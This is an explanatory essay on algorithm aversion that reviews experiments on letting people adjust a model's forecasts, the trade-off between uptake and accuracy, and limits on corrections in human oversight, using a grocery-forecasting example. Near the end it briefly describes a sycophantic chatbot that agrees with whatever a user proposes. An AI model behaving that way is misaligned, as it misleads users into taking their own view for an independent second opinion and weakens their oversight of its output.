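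These figures show that interventions can make people less averse to algorithms, but they don't show that decisions improve. Capogrosso and colleagues suggest further tests of two approaches: telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither changes the algorithm's accuracy. Tariq and colleagues made people judge identical errors less harshly by presenting the algorithm as the conventional choice, which also leaves its accuracy unchanged.

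Other people's approval of an algorithm is useful evidence only if they were able to judge it. A grocery manager who had just seen a system make three bad forecasts could learn a lot from the opinions of 200 other managers if each had compared its forecasts with two years of sales. The manager would learn very little if most of them had kept the system because the supplier told them that everyone else liked it.

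## Letting users adjust the output

The grocery manager can be shown track records, probabilities or other people's opinions, but she still has to either follow the system's forecast or reject it. The supplier could also let her change it. She might be more willing to keep the system after three misses if she could correct the forecasts she doubted, and a forecast she has changed may still be better than one she makes alone.

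Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested this idea in three experiments, which *Management Science* published in 2018.

### Choosing a model that can be changed

In Study 1, 288 people at a university laboratory estimated the percentile scores of 20 real high school students on a maths test from nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model that had the same facts. They read that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Three groups had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own for all 20 students:

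| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% |

A fourth group saw every forecast and could use it as much or as little as they liked.

People who couldn't change the forecasts made larger errors than each of the other groups and earned less. They were no worse at forecasting, but fewer of them used the model. In the fourth group, nobody's average error exceeded 28 percentiles. Seeing the model's figure first seems to have kept people close to it. Forecasts made after seeing it differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 among people who forecast without seeing it.

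The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In Study 2, with 816 people recruited online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. The share was 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 5 or up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. Those with a limit of 2 moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Such small changes can do little to correct a model that misses by 17.5 percentiles, so people probably valued having some say more than any accuracy they could gain from it. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test limits below 2 or above 10.

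People are more willing to use forecasts they can adjust slightly, whether the forecasts come from an algorithm or another person. In a supplementary experiment, letting people move forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose the model's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%.

People in these experiments knew the model's average error when they chose, but they had not watched it make mistakes. The model also gave no probabilities, so the experiments tested responses to an accurate model rather than a calibrated one.

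### After people learned their results

In Study 3, 818 participants made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, half of them had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. They then learned their average error and chose a method for the second round.

More than 80% of every group chose to keep using the model in some form. In the second round, 30% of the people who had been able to change its forecasts chose to give up that option and use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had already had to use it unchanged.

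People who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts also ended up more confident in the model relative to themselves. But the other group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had received no feedback that might have lowered their opinion of their ability. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the difference.

It is less clear whether the freedom to make changes protects confidence when people learn about errors. An earlier manuscript of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, which describes four studies instead of three, reports that satisfaction and confidence fell significantly after feedback only among people who couldn't change the model's forecasts, even though they had performed slightly better than the others. The later version leaves this comparison out of the main text because people gave their second ratings while looking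 at two alternative methods. People who had just learned that others could change the forecasts might have become less satisfied for that reason alone.

Participants also learned only their average error over ten forecasts, so Study 3 can't show how they would have reacted to three bad misses in a row. *When Algorithms Err*, by Kim, Yang and Zhang, comes closer to testing this. Early errors did significantly more damage than late ones, but not when people had more control over how they used the predictions. This is promising for a good new system that has bad luck in its first weeks, but only if control made early errors less damaging. The difference could also have shrunk because late errors did more damage.

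### When the exchange pays

Letting people change forecasts can make each forecast worse and still improve the average, if enough people use the model who otherwise would not. The second round of Study 3 provides figures for a worked example:

| Method | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model's forecasts, changed by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model's forecasts, changed freely | 20.3 |
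| Own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Participants chose their own methods, so some of these differences may reflect who chose each method. If the methods themselves caused the differences, letting users make limited changes would not increase the error, so any increase in the number of users would be a gain. Letting them make unrestricted changes would add about 2 percentiles to the error.

The average error is 18.2 when people use the model unchanged, 20.3 when they use it and can change it freely, and 24.5 when they don't use it. Suppose 32 people in 100 would use the model unchanged, and 76 would use it if they could change it freely. Without changes, the average error of all 100 people is 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5, or 22.5. With changes, it is 0.76 × 20.3 + 0.24 × 24.5, or 21.3. Allowing changes therefore lowers the average error, even though it makes the forecasts of those who use the model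 worse than the model's own. But if 80 people would have used the model unchanged, allowing changes would raise the average error from 19.5 to 20.3, even if all 100 then used it.

In general, allowing changes lowers the average error if

(share of users with changes ÷ share of users without) > (own error − model's error) ÷ (own error − error after changes)

With the figures above, the right-hand side is about 1.5, so the number of users has to rise by about half:

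| Share who would use the model unchanged | Share who must use it if they can change it freely |
|---|---|
| 20% | 30% |
| 32% | 47% |
| 47% | 70% |
| 60% | 89% |
| More than about 67% | The exchange cannot pay |

The increase in Study 2, from 47% to about 70%, would barely have been enough. A company that can require its staff to use a model gains no extra users by letting them adjust its output. In the first round of Study 3, when participants had no choice of method, those who had to use the model unchanged were significantly more accurate than those who could adjust its output freely. They were also less satisfied, and Dietvorst and colleagues warn that employees in this position may press for a different system.

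The same reasoning applies to how long one person keeps a system. Suppose the manager's changes would reduce the grocery system's accuracy from 80% to 77%, still well above her own 65%. Over 100 weeks, she would get 15 more correct forecasts from the unchanged system than from her own judgment, and 12 more from the changed one. Letting her make changes is worthwhile if it keeps her using the system for all 100 weeks and she would otherwise have dropped it before week 80.

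### Replications and control over the process

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task. They asked 280 people to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. The model's forecasts were off by about 80 bikes on average. When people couldn't change the forecasts, 51% chose to use the model, compared with 74% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes. Charts showing how the model worked made no significant difference to this choice.

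People's average error was 128 bikes when they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 110 when they could make limited changes and 100 when they could change them freely. The last two figures did not differ significantly. These averages need not contradict the finding that limits improve accuracy, because the group with limited changes included the quarter of people who had turned the model down and forecast alone, whereas everyone in the group with free changes saw its forecasts.

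A rough calculation can separate the effect of limiting changes from the effect of showing everyone the forecasts. If the model missed by 80 bikes on the hours in the experiment, and people working alone were equally accurate in both groups, then people working alone would have missed by about 179. People who made limited changes would have missed by about 85, well below the 100 for people who changed the forecasts freely. A limit may therefore have improved accuracy here too, while showing everyone the forecasts helped even more.

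Dietvorst and colleagues gave people *outcome control*, a say in how a model's prediction affects the final decision. People can also have *process control*, a say in how the model is built. For example, the grocery supplier could let the manager choose between two forecasting methods or decide whether the system should take the weather into account.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) compared the two kinds of control in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*. Letting people choose the algorithm reduced their aversion to it, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving people both process and outcome control worked no better than giving them one. The results only partly confirmed the earlier findings on outcome control. Their 2022 workshop paper on the project, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*,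 discusses the difficulty of replicating such experiments with online workers.

Letting users choose the algorithm may also reduce accuracy less than letting them change every forecast. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites earlier research in which letting people choose the model made them more satisfied and less inclined to change its forecasts later. People are often good at avoiding the worst model, though they do not always pick the best one.

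### Corrections that miss the largest errors

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that letting people change the forecasts made them more likely to choose the model but made the results less accurate. They gave 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, the same maths test task and the same model. Participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, which the researchers had matched to the model's within 2 percentiles. The share choosing the model rose from 66% to 73% when people could change the forecasts, but the average error also rose, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

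The model and the alternative were equally accurate, so choosing the model more often brought no gain, and any changes that made its forecasts worse had to reduce overall accuracy. Most real overseers have a worse alternative to the model. If the alternative had been people's own forecasts, with an error of 24.5 percentiles as in Study 3, the gain from choosing the model more often would have roughly offset the harm from the changes, given the same uptake and errors.

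More worryingly, people corrected the worst forecasts less than the rest. In Sele and Chugunova's study, participants changed 60% of the worst quarter of forecasts, which missed by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the others. Their changes to the worst forecasts were also smaller (9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3). Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake".

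Participants may not have been able to catch the model's large errors, because they had the same facts the model used and received no feedback. If a student with an unpromising profile did very well on the test, the model's low forecast would have looked sensible to anyone reading that profile. Overseers have a better chance of catching large errors when they have information the model lacks, or when the error is absurd.

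A wrong recommendation can also mislead the person who is meant to check it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants with advice from what they believed was an AI system, and incorrect advice affected their judgments.

### Answers that users can already edit

People who use language models can already delete a paragraph, ask for another version or argue, which gives them more freedom than most participants in these experiments had. They most closely resemble the groups who could change forecasts freely, so a developer can't expect an edit button to increase use by much.

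Recent studies of AI tools suggest that people will work with output they dislike if they can fix it. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people writing with an AI tool were almost always dissatisfied with its drafts. Even those who used a lot of its text felt in control, and many described rewriting it in their own voice. People who adopted less of its text were more likely to disengage after judging its suggestions, but some still used it for grammar or phrasing. These are users' own accounts, and the study included no comparison with a tool whose text they couldn't edit.

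The amount of control may matter more in creative work than in forecasting, because someone editing a photograph can see at once that a slider doesn't go far enough, while a forecaster who can adjust an estimate by only 2 percentiles has to wait for the result. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), people felt in control of a photo-editing assistant as long as they could adjust or reject its changes, though this depended on the range of adjustment it offered. One participant also wanted to be able to turn it off.

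People who can edit an AI's output don't necessarily check it for mistakes. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, notes that workers may accept, edit, ignore or avoid an AI's suggestions, and cites a finding by Dell'Acqua that workers often make less effort as AI tools improve. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were unsure of an answer were about as easy to persuade of a falsehood as of the truth. Users who are unsure can therefore edit an answer's style without correcting its mistakes.

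Arguing with a chatbot also differs from changing a forecast. If the grocery manager raises her system's forecast from 400 lettuces to 500, she knows that the extra 100 were her idea. If she tells a chatbot that 400 seems low and it replies that 500 is more realistic, she may think she has a second opinion in favour of 500. But a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with whatever she suggested. She can reduce this risk by asking for a forecast before giving her own view and writing down the answer. She can then also check later whether her objections improved the forecast.

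A 10-percentile limit on adjustments has no obvious equivalent for text. Deleting the word "not" from a chatbot's medical advice is a tiny edit that reverses its meaning. Limits are easier to apply when a language model gives a number, such as a probability or a price.

### Limits on corrections in oversight

A limit on adjustments that improves ordinary forecasts can be dangerous when the system makes a serious error. Suppose the manager may change any order by at most 10%. If the system recommends 400 lettuces but she expects to sell only 200 because the council has closed the street outside a shop, she still has to order 360. If a software fault produces an order for 40,000, she can reduce it only to 36,000.

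A tight limit may also block the most useful changes. According to the earlier manuscript by Dietvorst and colleagues, a study of supply chain companies by Fildes and colleagues found that experts' large changes to forecasts reduced errors, while their small changes were unnecessary. A 10% limit would have blocked the large changes, which experts presumably made when they had important information that the algorithm lacked.

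A limit on how far people can adjust forecasts does more harm than good if serious errors are common enough. In Study 3, people who made limited changes missed by about 2.4 percentiles less than people who changed forecasts freely. But if some forecasts are wrong by 60 percentiles, and an overseer would notice these and correct them fully, a limit of 10 would leave 50 percentiles of each such error in place. The limit would then do net harm if more than about 1 forecast in 21 were this bad, assuming that harm grows in proportion to the error. If one uncorrected mistake could kill a patient, much rarer errors would justify removing the limit.

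Letting people change a limited number of forecasts by any amount has had mixed results. In the airline-passenger experiment in the earlier manuscript, 77% of people chose the model when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, compared with 47% when they could change none. Yet the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because some people who used the model changed its forecasts a lot.

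Limits can also defeat the legal purpose of oversight. Sele and Chugunova explain that European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with legal effects on people, and that lawmakers have turned to human oversight as a safeguard and quality control. An official who can move a defendant's risk score by only 2 points might feel more satisfied with the system but could not prevent a seriously wrong decision.

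A company could instead let the manager make small changes freely and ask her to give a reason for large ones. It would set no limit on the size of a change and give her a separate way to stop the system. Giving a reason such as a closed street would take little time, and being asked for one might discourage large changes based on a hunch. The company should also keep the system's original forecasts. Otherwise it would have a record only of the orders she placed, and neither she nor the supplier could tell whether the system or her changes caused the next three misses.
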